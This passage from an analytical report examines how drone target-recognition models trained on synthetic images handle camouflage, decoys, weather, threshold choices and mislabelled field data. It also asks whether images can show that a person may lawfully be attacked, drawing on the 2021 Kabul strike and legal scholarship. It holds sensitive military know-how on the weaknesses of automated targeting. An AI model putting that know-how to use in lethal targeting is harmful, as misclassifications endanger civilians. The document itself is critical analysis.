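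This is encouraging evidence that better synthetic images of a civilian vehicle can make a detector less likely to mistake the real one for a military vehicle, but the test was small. The detector had already been trained on front and rear views of the real SUV and pickup, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle unfamiliar civilian vehicles. The videos also had similar, static backgrounds. The researchers used test images to diagnose the mistakes, which may have made the improvement look larger than it would be on new footage. They plot how often the detector mistook the SUV for a BTR-70 at different angles, but they don't give an overall false-alarm rate for civilian vehicles.

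Photographs of ordinary vans and lorries are plentiful, so a developer might combine rendered tanks with photographed civilian vehicles. The detector could then learn a new shortcut, treating rendered objects as targets and photographed ones as non-targets. It might then miss real tanks in the field, where every image comes from a camera. A safer training set would include both rendered and photographed examples of each class, so that the way an image was made gives no clue to its class.

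TNO has used simulated targets with real non-targets in another field, sonar. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a classifier to find unexploded munitions on the seabed, using about 1,000 simulated views of two dummy munitions and several hundred real recordings of clutter. They tested it on 87 real images of the dummies and 153 new pieces of clutter. With ordinary sonar images, it did almost as well on the real dummies as on simulated ones, but it did substantially worse with a frequency-based representation of the same sound data.

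The sonar result suggests that such a mixture can work, but that success may depend on details of the data. The study also reports its results in a useful way, plotting the share of targets the classifier found against the share of clutter it wrongly reported, for every threshold. The same graph with tractors, vans and buses in place of the clutter would show a detector's civilian false-alarm rate at whatever threshold an armed force chose.

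Developers who render civilian vehicles would also have to model them in as much detail as the military ones. TNO's detector favoured several of the types with detailed 3D models. If the models of tanks and army trucks are detailed and those of civilian lorries are crude, a real lorry, which is also detailed, might look more like the military class.

The idea would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could train one detector on military vehicles alone and another on the same images plus rendered civilian vehicles, then set each threshold so that both find the same share of real military vehicles. They could then measure how much the rendered civilian vehicles helped by comparing how often each detector mistakes real civilian vehicles, including types absent from training, for military ones. The test would still need photographs of real military vehicles, which are hard to obtain,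 along with more readily available ones of vans and tractors.

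## Do the models still work when vehicles are camouflaged or imitated?

Camouflage makes detectors much less accurate. In a recent Dutch test on real photographs, a detector lost about a third of its score when the vehicles were covered with branches, nets or other materials. Adding artificially camouflaged images to its training data recovered a little under half of the loss. The test did not measure how often the detector misclassified a covered civilian vehicle as a hidden military one. That error will probably become more common if an armed force adjusts its detectors to find the vehicles they have been missing.

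### What camouflage removes from an image

Detectors rely heavily on edges, shapes and surface patterns. Branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, so the straight line of a hull or gun barrel no longer stands out. Colours similar to the surroundings reduce contrast, and mud hides the texture of wheels, hatches and tracks. Some covers also mask heat from a drone's infrared camera. The US Army's sniper course has been evaluating such material, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Snipers Test Signature Management Tech to Enhance Health, Safety*.

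Camouflage is hard to simulate. A developer can easily put a camouflage pattern on a 3D model, but the pattern is flat and leaves the outline unchanged, whereas real branches stick out, wilt and fall off. Because crews improvise, two tanks of the same type may look quite different, and either may look different again after a week of snow. Image generators don't solve this by themselves. Fokkinga and colleagues found that theirs often failed to hide part of a vehicle when instructed to, for example behind boulders.

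### Camouflage, occlusion, weather and decoys

Camouflage mostly causes the detector to miss vehicles, because it leaves fewer recognisable features and the detector's confidence score falls below the threshold. At close range, the detector may still find the vehicle but confuse it with another type.

Partial occlusion means that an object, such as a wall or a tree, blocks part of the vehicle from view. The rest looks normal, so the classification depends on which part is visible. A turret above a wall is still good evidence of a tank. But the wheels and cargo bed of a truck could belong to an army or a builder, and a detector may mistake either one for the other.

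Poor weather degrades the whole scene, so fog that hides a tank can also hide details that would identify a civilian vehicle, such as the windows of a bus. Testers should therefore expect both misses and false alarms.

A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, causes a false alarm even when the image is clear. A good copy will score about as high as a real tank, so no threshold will separate the two. Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I lists both decoys and camouflage as permitted ruses. A strike on a decoy wastes a drone, and if the decoy is beside a house, the strike could also kill civilians while destroying nothing of military value.

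A single score for "difficult conditions" would mix these errors together. A detector could improve at finding tanks under nets while getting no better, or even worse, at recognising a bus in fog.

### Real photographs of camouflaged vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial camouflage helps it detect vehicles under real camouflage. The researchers, most of them at TNO, trained Grounding DINO on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs from the web showing seven of those types under camouflage. The camouflage was foliage in 93 photographs, netting in 141, and multispectral covers, which are meant to work against more than one kind of sensor, in 69.

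The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6% on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged vehicles of the same seven types. These figures are averages over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so they are stricter than the scores in TNO's earlier work, which used a 50% threshold. The two sets contain different photographs, so differences in angle or background may explain some of the drop.

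The researchers added camouflage to the training photographs with two image-editing models, Qwen and Flux, which change a picture according to written instructions. They also drew plain black bars across the photographs to measure how much a detector improves just from training on partly hidden vehicles. The best results came from training on three-quarters original and one-quarter altered images. The table gives the average mAP over three training runs.

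| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 86.6% | 56.8% | 54.1% | 60.4% | 75.4% |
| With black bars added | 87.5% | 62.6% | 58.6% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| With Flux camouflage | 87.3% | 61.4% | 59.1% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| With Qwen camouflage | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 70.9% |
| With Qwen camouflage, after adapting Qwen to real examples | 86.1% | 67.5% | 68.9% | 74.3% | 76.5% |

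(The "all camouflage" column is not an average of the three columns after it, because the researchers calculated it afresh on the combined photographs.)

The black bars look nothing like camouflage but still raised the score by 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for Qwen's edits. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning to recognise a vehicle by its visible parts. Covering parts of an image doesn't seem to help everywhere, though. *Search and Rescue with Airborne Optical Sectioning* (2020) reports that placing random rectangles over thermal training images did not improve detection in single images.

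Realism mattered most for foliage, where Qwen's edits outperformed the bars by 15.6 points. For multispectral covers, Qwen's edits lowered the score from 75.4% to 70.9%. Stein and colleagues think Qwen had been trained on few images of such covers and drew them badly. They adapted Qwen using 14 real photographs of vehicles under multispectral covers, each paired with a version in which Qwen had removed the cover. This raised the score to 76.5%, although results varied a lot between runs. Raising the synthetic share to half gave a more consistent 79.8% on multispectral covers but reduced the overall camouflage score to 64.9%.

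So training on the wrong camouflage can be worse than training on none. This is a problem for a developer who has to guess what camouflage an enemy will use next month, because the remedy was to obtain real photographs of it. A handful may be enough, but someone has to take them before the model can be retrained.

The editing models also changed the vehicles. In one case, a model told to add netting enlarged the barrel, and in another the barrel disappeared. The researchers judged about 10% of the edited images faulty, but removing them made no meaningful difference to the results. Training only on edited images did much more harm, especially with Flux, where the score on real camouflage fell to 30.0%.

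Most of the test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. The hard part was telling similar types apart, such as one howitzer from another, which matters little for distinction. A drone a kilometre away must first detect that there is a vehicle under the branches. The test also had no class for civilian vehicles, so it could not measure whether false alarms on covered tractors changed as the score rose from 56.8% to 69.9%.

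### Camouflage and small detectors

Truong, Tran and Phan (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Synthetic Data Refinement for Lightweight Military Camouflaged Object Detection*, tested six detectors small enough to run on a cheap drone, including YOLOv8 Nano, the model Scaleout used. They worked with MHCD2022, a public collection of 3,000 images of camouflaged people, tanks, other military vehicles, aircraft and warships. They trained the detectors on various mixtures of original and synthetic images but always tested them on the same 600 original images.

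The synthetic images came from the team's earlier work. In one study, which Fokkinga and colleagues cite for its work on occlusion and camouflage, the team showed that rendered images could improve detection and tried restyling them to look more real. A later system rendered ten 3D models per class in jungle, desert and snow, and automatically chose a camouflage texture close to the colour of the background. In a separate project, the team restyled 366 real training photographs of the rarer classes to imitate different weather and seasons, and kept 2,680 of the results.

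The 2026 study added a filter for the rendered images. A neural network turns each object in an image into a list of numbers, f, describing its appearance. For each class, the researchers calculated the average μ of these lists over the real and restyled images, and a matrix Σ that records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. They then measured how far each rendered object lay from the average:

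distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance penalises a difference more heavily the less real images vary in that respect. The researchers used it to keep the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the rendered images in each class.

For all six detectors, keeping the closest half of the synthetic images worked better than keeping all of them. The best result was an mAP of 73.7% under the half-overlap rule, up from 68.0% for the same detector without synthetic images. But the filter tends to keep camouflage that resembles the camouflage in the photographs, so it may discard the unusual examples that would prepare a detector for new kinds of camouflage.

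The paper states that no detector became worse overall with added images, but its results include two small drops, from 68.0% to 67.6% and from 66.1% to 65.4%. Differences that small may be due to chance.

Adding all the rendered images raised YOLOv8 Nano's overall mAP from 65.9% to 69.2%, largely because its score for warships rose from 66.8% to 86.1%, but its score for military vehicles other than tanks fell from 42.3% to 35.0%. No detector scored above 51.9% for that class with any mixture of training images. The class presumably includes trucks and other vehicles that resemble civilian traffic, so reliable detection would matter most to civilians here.

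The scores for military vehicles are also uncertain. The training set contains only 145 military vehicles, and if the test set has the same proportion, it contains about 36. A few lucky or unlucky detections could therefore change the score by several points. About three-quarters of the labelled objects in the training set are people, but detecting a camouflaged soldier does not establish whether he may be attacked.

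### Simulated rain and snow

In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues covered real photographs of 18 types of military vehicle with grey shapes. Some shapes were large, such as vertical bars. Others were thin streaks or tiny dots that imitated rain or snow. They increased the cover from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points and measured how often various versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, named the vehicle correctly.

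One version was right 81% of the time on clear photographs. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when bars covered about 80% of the image, and by 60.2 points when rain covered the same share. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle intact, while fine streaks of rain damage every piece a little. Heat maps of the areas that influenced another version's answers suggest that with even 20% rain, it relied somewhat less on the vehicle and more on the background.

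Accuracy in snow also depended on the type of model. A convolutional network, which builds up its picture from small neighbouring patches, and a transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image from the start, were equally accurate on clear photographs. Averaged over all levels of snow, the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38%. Larger models also generally did better. These results are a reason to carefully test small drone detectors such as YOLOv8 Nano in snow, since they are mostly convolutional. The results don't prove that these detectors fail, because the experiment used a different kind of model and grey dots are a crude imitation of snow. The only labels available to the models were military types, so the experiment also couldn't measure whether snow makes a civilian van look like an army truck.

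### Lowering the threshold to find hidden vehicles

If an armed force's drones keep missing camouflaged vehicles, it can lower the confidence threshold. A tank under branches that scores 0.4 will then count as a target, but so will a harvester under a tarpaulin with the same score.

A precision-recall curve for camouflaged vehicles among civilian traffic would show how serious this is. Neither Stein and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues publish one, so the following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an area contains 40 military vehicles, half of them camouflaged, and 960 civilian vehicles. Sixty of the civilian vehicles are confusers, such as covered farm machinery or lorries parked under trees.

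| Threshold | Military, in the open (of 20) | Military, camouflaged (of 20) | Confusers (of 60) | Other civilian vehicles (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 72% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 24 | 27 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds seven military vehicles and ten civilian ones to the detections. Lowering it further to 0.3 adds six military vehicles and 39 civilian ones. A commander who looked only at overall precision, which falls to 42%, would miss that only about 13% of the detections added by this last step are military. The model had already detected nearly all the vehicles in the open, so almost all the benefit of lowering the threshold comes from hidden vehicles, where the evidence is weakest.

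Those extra detections are also the hardest to defend legally. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. A low score for a half-hidden shape is a reason to look again from another angle or ask someone nearby, and a drone that can do neither should probably not attack.

Better training can sometimes help a detector find more hidden objects with little increase in false detections. Lenhard and colleagues, who detect drones against trees and buildings, replaced a simple synthetic training set with a larger, more realistic one plus some real images. On real test images with many trees, their main detector's miss rate fell from 33.5% to 13.9%, while the share of its detections that were false rose from 0.7% to 1.1%.

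In images with mostly buildings in the background, misses fell from 44.9% to 20.5%, but the share of detections that were false rose from 6.6% to 16.6%. For every 1,000 drones in the images, that means about 244 more correct detections and 119 more false ones. When the researchers used smaller crops of the same scenes, both error rates fell. A developer therefore can't assume that retraining will avoid the tradeoff, or that a good result in one setting will carry over to another.

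Training on camouflage could also create a new confusion. The simplified classifier described earlier gives weight to features that are more common in targets than in non-targets. If a quarter of the tanks in the training images are under nets and none of the non-targets is covered, "covered" becomes evidence of a tank, with a weight of 0.25. A hay trailer under a tarpaulin then scores closer to the threshold for a target. If a quarter of the non-targets are also covered, the weight falls to zero. Developers who add camouflage to the tanks in their training images should therefore add tarpaulins to the tractors too, then measure false alarms on real covered tractors.

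### Can onboard recognition see through decoys?

CSIS is more optimistic about these systems. One of its key findings, reproduced by Low (2025) on his blog, is that AI software in Ukraine counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. CSIS adds in the same passage that the models need continuous updates with real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy refines its methods.

The first claim is plausible within limits. Software doesn't get tired, and it may detect a faint regular pattern under a net that a soldier watching shaky video would miss. But the claim has no error rate, and Stein and colleagues' results suggest that camouflage missing from the training data can still reduce accuracy sharply. The case is even weaker for decoys. A detector that relies on appearance will normally classify a good decoy as a real vehicle, unless its developers have trained it on that kind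 of decoy or given it other evidence, such as heat. Counting successful strikes won't show whether a model can distinguish decoys from real vehicles either, because a burning decoy might look like a burning tank in drone footage.

If the models need constant updates, any success against camouflage is temporary, because it applies to a particular version of the model and the methods the enemy was using when the developers collected the data. The CSIS finding is therefore evidence that a well-supplied developer can keep up for a while. A buyer should ask how the model performs between a change in camouflage and the next update.

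### Retraining on field data

Drones in the field record the nets, mud and improvised armour that developers struggle to simulate. Units can send these images back for labelling, and the developer can then retrain the model and distribute a new version. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes the data in Ukraine's battle management systems, Delta and OCHI, as an advantage over Russia for this reason.

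Labels are hard to get right because nobody can walk behind enemy lines to look under a tarpaulin. If a drone attacks a covered harvester and the crew records it as a destroyed truck, the footage may enter the training set as an example of a military truck. The retrained model will then be more likely to classify covered harvesters as military trucks, and each new strike may produce another wrong label. Vehicles the model misses tend to stay out of the data unless someone finds them by other means.

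Wrong labels can also make test results misleading. Suppose a test set contains 200 covered vehicles, all labelled military, but 20 of them are farm machines. A detector that reports all 200 will appear to have perfect precision and recall. A better one that reports only the 180 military vehicles will appear to have missed 10% of its targets. A developer relying on these scores would choose the first detector, which endangers farmers by reporting their machines as military.

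Federated learning makes such errors harder to find. In this method, each unit trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends back only the changed numbers inside the model. A central server combines the copies, commonly by a weighted average:

new model = Σ (nₖ / n) × model from unit k

where nₖ is the number of images that unit k used and n is the total for all units. The method has real advantages for an army, since sensitive footage stays with the unit and some radio links are too poor to carry video. But a unit that supplies 400 of 1,000 images has 40% of the influence. If it has labelled harvesters as trucks, its mistake can spread to drones in every other unit, including those in farming areas. The staff at the centre never see the images, so they can't spot the harvesters. They can only test the combined model on images whose labels somebody has checked independently.

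Retraining a model on correctly labeled images can still make it less accurate when snow obscures the view. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the last layer of one CLIP model on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 84.0% (the paper's summary gives 88.0%). With simulated snow over 30% of the image, however, retraining lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 43.1%. Tests on clear photographs alone would have missed this drop. Retraining the whole model gave 93.3% on clear photographs and accuracy at least about as good as the original's at every level of snow.

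Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, on a "six week learning cycle on the battlefield". The cycle is fastest in electronic warfare, and camouflage may change at a different pace. If developers released a new model every six weeks, repeating the 3,000-encounter test described earlier for each one would require around 70 encounters a day. Updating less often would make testing easier but leave drones with an outdated model for longer.

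### The US Army's trials in 2026

The US Army is trying to adapt its aided target recognition software quickly. Its C5ISR Center, which researches sensors, communications and related technology, has tested the software with an operational unit and used the soldiers' feedback to adapt it for drone missions. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army trains the models on images of relevant targets from a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions.

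That is a statement of purpose, and the report gives no figures for camouflaged vehicles, decoys or civilian false alarms. The Army still plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Before the test, the centre is combining the recognition software with software that lets drones work in groups. Yuma is in a desert, so a good result there would be limited evidence about a tank under trees or a tractor in snow. The group software also needs testing for shared errors, since drones running the same model may all make the same mistake about a covered vehicle.

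The U.S. Army presents the software as help for soldiers. Its article *C5ISR Center Research Connects Aided Target Recognition with Small UAS*, reprinted by Soldier Systems Daily (2025), lists aims that include reducing fatigue and automatically alerting a squad to threats, so that nobody has to search a video feed for hours. Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026) reports that a related Pentagon project requires a human in the loop. That project is mainly about shooting down drones, with vehicles and people as secondary targets.

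A low threshold is much easier to justify in this advisory role. If the software marks 50 covered shapes and a soldier rejects most of them after a closer look, the soldier loses time. But the soldier needs enough time and a clear enough view to reject them, and a tarpaulin hides a harvester from a person as well as from a detector. If the Army later used the same model in a drone that attacks without approval, it would have to choose a new threshold and test again, because no soldier would be rejecting false alarms before a strike.

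## Can an image show whether a person may be attacked?

An image can show that someone is wearing a uniform, holding a rifle or raising both hands. Whether an attacker may lawfully target that person depends on other facts, such as which group they belong to and what they are doing. Sometimes the image is good evidence of those facts. But a lawful target and a protected person can also look the same, and software that has only the image can't tell them apart, however good its training.

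### Visible cues and legal facts

A developer who renders a T-90 tank knows that the label "T-90" is correct, because the label describes a shape. Shape doesn't determine whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, so software has to infer this from cues, any of which can be misleading.

| Visible cue | Legal fact it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Membership of an armed force | Medics and chaplains wear uniforms, and some fighters don't |
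| Weapon | Membership, or direct participation in hostilities | Guards, hunters and rescue workers may carry weapons |
| Posture | Current conduct, surrender or injury | Someone lying down may be wounded, asleep or taking aim |
| Company | Membership of a group | Drivers, prisoners and relatives may be standing among soldiers |

The law requires people to make some of these facts visible. Combatants must generally distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack, and soldiers who want to surrender must express that intention clearly. Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an attacker therefore doesn't have to work out an enemy's secret intentions. His argument is persuasive for surrender, since the law protects an act that a camera may be able to record. It is less so for a civilian who lays mines or carries messages for an armed group, because that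 person has good reason to look like any other civilian.

### Four pairs that can look alike from the air

In a valley where shepherds and night watchmen own rifles, a fighter on his way to an ambush may look just like them. Wood accepts that in civil wars and failed states, fighters and civilians may wear the same clothes and carry the same arms. They differ in membership or conduct. If a man has a continuous combat role in an armed group, the other side may attack him even when he isn't fighting, while a hunter with the same rifle remains protected.

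Even a perfect rifle detector would be a poor guide to who is a fighter in a place where civilians also carry rifles and far outnumber the fighters. Suppose a valley has 50 fighters and 950 civilians, and that 90% of the fighters and 20% of the civilians carry rifles. The detector would flag 45 fighters and 190 civilians, so only 19% of the people it flagged would be fighters. At a front line with 950 soldiers and 50 civilians, the same rates of rifle carrying would raise that figure to 99%.

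A soldier who is attacking and one who is giving up may both be walking towards the enemy. The Red Cross commentary that Wood cites lists several recognised ways to surrender, including laying down arms and raising both hands, hoisting a white flag, and saying aloud that one is surrendering, which a camera can't record. With the narrow camera described earlier, a forearm is about one pixel thick at 100 metres, so a raised arm may disappear or look like an arm lifting a rifle. Sharper images and more training pictures of people surrendering would help, because the gesture is visible. But the soldier also has to make the gesture before the drone is too close to turn away.

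An army medic may wear the same camouflage and helmet as a rifleman and may carry a light weapon to defend patients. Often the main visible difference is an armband with a red cross, which would be about one pixel wide at 100 metres. The medic's body may also hide it. A medic's protection from attack comes from the medic's duties, so a medic who has lost the armband is still protected. In a single frame, that medic and a rifleman giving first aid may look identical.

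A farmer digging beside a road and someone laying a mine may both be bending over a hole with a shovel. Laying an improvised bomb can amount to direct participation in hostilities, but Wood lists it among activities that are hard to detect, along with keeping lookout and using a mobile phone to direct mortar fire. If the mine is already underground, even a very sharp image may contain nothing that distinguishes the farmer from the minelayer.

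### What more training data can't fix

Suppose a drone flies past 1,000 people digging beside roads. Ten are laying mines, 990 are farmers, and nothing in the drone's images distinguishes the two groups. If the software attacks everyone, it will hit 99 farmers for every person laying a mine. If it attacks a random tenth of them, the ratio will be the same on average. Changing the threshold or adding training images can't improve it.

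Statisticians call the smallest error rate that any classifier could achieve with a given kind of evidence the Bayes error:

lowest possible error rate = average of min(q, 1 − q) over all images

where q is the share of people producing a given image who may lawfully be attacked. For the diggers, q is 0.01, so the lowest possible error rate is 1%. Software achieves it by never attacking any of them. The rule on doubt leads to the same result.

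New evidence can reduce the error, but it has to be strong. Suppose the drone can circle for ten minutes, and 90% of those laying mines leave in that time, compared with 20% of the farmers. Then 9 people laying mines and 198 farmers leave, so q for someone who leaves rises only from 1% to about 4%. A report from someone who saw the mine would be far more useful than another million pictures of people digging.

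Many mistakes about people are easier to correct. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area where US forces had been attacked before. The soldiers took them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers also mistook their metal sickles for guns. They killed one and injured four others, all aged between six and seventeen.

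A sickle and a rifle have different shapes, so a closer view and better training could help software avoid mistaking one for the other. The soldiers also inferred hostile intent from the earlier attacks. No picture of the women could directly confirm or refute that inference, although a clear view of them cutting grass would have been good evidence against it.

Synthetic images can help a classifier recognise sickles, because a developer can render thousands of people holding sickles, rifles, hoes and brooms, from every angle and distance, and label each object correctly. They don't help it tell a farmer from a mine-layer when the two look the same. If a developer renders 5,000 of each as the same figure with the same shovel, a well-trained model will give every image a score of about 0.5, because half the training images had each label. That score depends on the mix the developer chose and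 doesn't measure what share of people on a real road are laying mines.

If the developer instead gives the farmers straw hats and the mine-layers dark jackets, the model may classify every rendered figure correctly because it has learned the developer's assumption about clothes. It would also score perfectly on new images from the same software, since they share that assumption, but a real farmer in a dark jacket would risk being attacked as a mine-layer.

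### What vision research has measured on people

One of the few relevant measurements comes from the camouflage study by Truong and colleagues, whose data set includes a "person" class. Trained on real images alone, their six small detectors had an average precision of 81% to 86% for this class at the usual 50% overlap threshold. Adding all the rendered images to the training set changed the scores by −1.3 to +0.5 percentage points.

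Synthetic images barely improved the detection of people, probably because the real images already contained so many. The mixture that gave the best overall result lowered the detector's score for people from 84.8% to 83.1%. Truong and colleagues suggest that restyling real photographs makes the training images slightly less like the test images, which helps rare classes but can harm common ones.

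The detectors trained on real images scored only 49% to 55% for people under the stricter measure, which averages over several overlap thresholds. Their boxes often fit loosely, which could matter if another program had to search the box for a weapon or an armband. The study gives no image distances for people and no separate miss or false-alarm rates.

The data set also has no civilian class. Labeling a farmer in a brown coat crouching in a field as a "person" would count as a correct detection.

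There is even less evidence about weapons. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security system that reportedly identifies the type of weapon someone is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. It scans people at short range as they follow the same path through a doorway or turnstile. The article gives no false-alarm rate, and the result is little guide to how well a moving drone could identify a weapon carried by a man in a field 300 metres away. The 2019 search experiment described earlier did include armed and unarmed people, but it counted errors made by human participants.

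Wood says machines can reliably recognise patterns that indicate surrender, such as laying down arms and raising hands. His example is a family of South Korean guard systems, which are "claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender and to demand surrender aloud. He says machines can also match clothing to an enemy uniform, and cites two earlier publications. He reports no error rates or distances for either ability. Both seem technically plausible, especially at close range, but a commander would need to know how often a system misses raised hands in smoke, at dusk or from above.

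None of these tests used civilians and combatants of verified status as its classes. Trabucco and Heller wrote in 2022 that there were no systematic comparisons of how well machines and soldiers comply with the law. It is hard to see how anyone could build a large test set of people whose status had been verified. Researchers could have actors play farmers, medics and riflemen, but the test would then measure how well software recognised the researchers' idea of each role. With footage from a real war, somebody would have to investigate who each person was, which can take weeks and may produce a wrong answer at first.

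### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. US forces were evacuating people from the city's airport, where an attack three days earlier had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. In a briefing on the strike, U.S. Central Command (2021) described more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. A recurring report was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack.

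At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that US intelligence had linked to ISIS-K, and its occupants collected a bag. American personnel followed the car for about eight hours, with up to six remotely piloted MQ-9 Reaper drones available for surveillance. In the afternoon, they saw men loading it with what they took to be explosives. At 4:53 p.m., they fired a Hellfire missile at the car after it had backed into a compound about three kilometres from the airport.

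Several of the observations were accurate. The car stopped at the suspicious compound, and the men loaded heavy-looking objects into the car. U.S. Central Command still maintained after the strike that ISIS-K had used the compound, and somebody fired rockets from there at the airport the next day. The mistake was to infer from these observations that the men were preparing an attack, because aid workers moving water jugs can look much the same on video as attackers moving explosives.

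The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) drew on 29 interviews, 22 of them with people directly involved. According to its public summary, the assessment came mainly from how people interpreted intelligence and the movements of the car and its occupants. Execution errors, combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs) and communication breakdowns, led to the civilian casualties, according to the summary. The investigation found no violation of law.

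The summary doesn't attribute any part of the decision to software. Vergun reports in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul* that drone operators and intelligence analysts did the monitoring. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't rule out that some program helped to track the car or sort the intelligence. But the public evidence describes people misreading a situation, and it doesn't support using Kabul as an example of a targeting algorithm's error.

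Just before the launch, the strike team made a different kind of error by believing that only two adult men were present. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike that killed 10* reports that the review found video from two minutes earlier showing a child in the compound, whom nobody noticed at the time. The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* notes that the footage was poor. Software that highlighted every moving figure might still have prompted someone to look again, but it couldn't have determined whether the driver worked for ISIS-K or an aid group.

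An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* said the personnel "saw what they wanted to see". The ACLU has represented the family, but the inspector general similarly found confirmation bias. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, notes that US personnel used driving habits to judge whether the Kabul driver was a militant. It also cites a 2017 strike in which a vehicle's speed was the reason for the attack. Officials who reviewed the footage afterwards quickly identified those killed as children.

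The explosion in Kabul seemed at first to confirm that the car contained a bomb, because the fireball was much larger than a Hellfire missile normally produces. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the larger fireball. U.S. Central Command acknowledged the mistake on 17 September. For nearly three weeks, anyone adding the footage to a training set could have labelled it as a successful strike on a car bomb.

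At the briefing, the commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that the strike had not been rushed and that there had been no time to study the target's routine. If eight hours with several drones was too little time, a small drone that searches for a few minutes is much less likely to establish what a civilian-looking person is doing.

### Are the critics misreading the law?

In 2020 the legal scholar Elliot Winter argued that the technology of the time could not satisfy the principle of distinction. Trabucco and Heller quote his later work, which finds that machines have succeeded at observation and recognition but that their judgement is still worse than people's. Wood cites Winter's 2020 article, among other sources, for the claim that machines can recognise uniforms. Winter and Wood may therefore disagree less about recognition than about how much judgement must follow it.

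The roboticist Noel Sharkey is more pessimistic. As Trabucco and Heller summarise his argument, sensors may be able to detect a human but not much else about them, nobody has a definition of "civilian" that could be programmed, and the necessary common sense probably can't be computed. The claim about sensors is out of date, since even a small detector can now do more than find a human shape. The point about definitions remains strong, because a person is a civilian mainly by not belonging to an armed force, and there is no visible sign of not belonging to one.

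Trabucco and Heller reply that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They cite research attributing nearly half the civilian casualties in the Afghan war to human misidentification, although that figure presumably covers only casualties caused by US or allied forces. They also note that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War.

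This is a fair challenge, and Kabul supports it. A machine also doesn't fear for its life, so it could wait for better evidence where a soldier might shoot first. But a drone with a small battery can't wait long, and software can be biased as soldiers can. If nearly everyone holding a long object in the training images is armed, the model will tend to classify a broom as a rifle.

Wood argues that the critics ask the wrong question. He judges each attack rather than the weapon itself, as with the anti-tank weapons discussed earlier. When there is no fighting, he says, telling disguised fighters from civilians will probably be "practically impossible" for software, as it is for soldiers. He would treat each person as a civilian until that person uses a weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target, for instance by pointing it at friendly troops.

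This rule would have prevented the Kabul strike, because nobody in the car was seen using a weapon. Because it protects people whose conduct is ambiguous, it would also let a real car bomb through. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, a guard may point a rifle at a looter, and the camera may not show whom the guard is aiming at.

Wood tests his view with an imaginary command centre in a city, containing soldiers and five to ten civilian staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that using the drone satisfies distinction because the commander directs it at a military objective, as with the bomb, and it kills fewer civilians. He adds that the drone isn't an agent, so it can't carry out an attack in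 the legal sense.

The argument is persuasive for a building that is already a lawful target, but it doesn't carry over easily to a drone that searches a village for armed people. The commander of such a drone can't name a command centre as the target, and each person the software selects looks much more like the object of a separate attack. Wood's conclusion also requires the commander to know roughly how many civilians the drone will mistake for soldiers, and the tests described above don't provide that number for any real system.

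Wood's discussion of the wounded raises a similar difficulty. Under the Rendulic Rule, which comes from a trial after the Second World War, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman in a trench may therefore be expected to recognise that an enemy is incapacitated when a pilot overhead could not. Wood applies the same reasoning to drones with limited sensors.

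Wood argues that this does not excuse an army for using a drone with poor perception, because a system's limitations determine where and how a commander may use it. He also accepts that autonomous weapons arguably need some minimal ability to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, unless commanders use the weapons in a way that makes this unnecessary, such as for a single strike that can't hit people it has already wounded.

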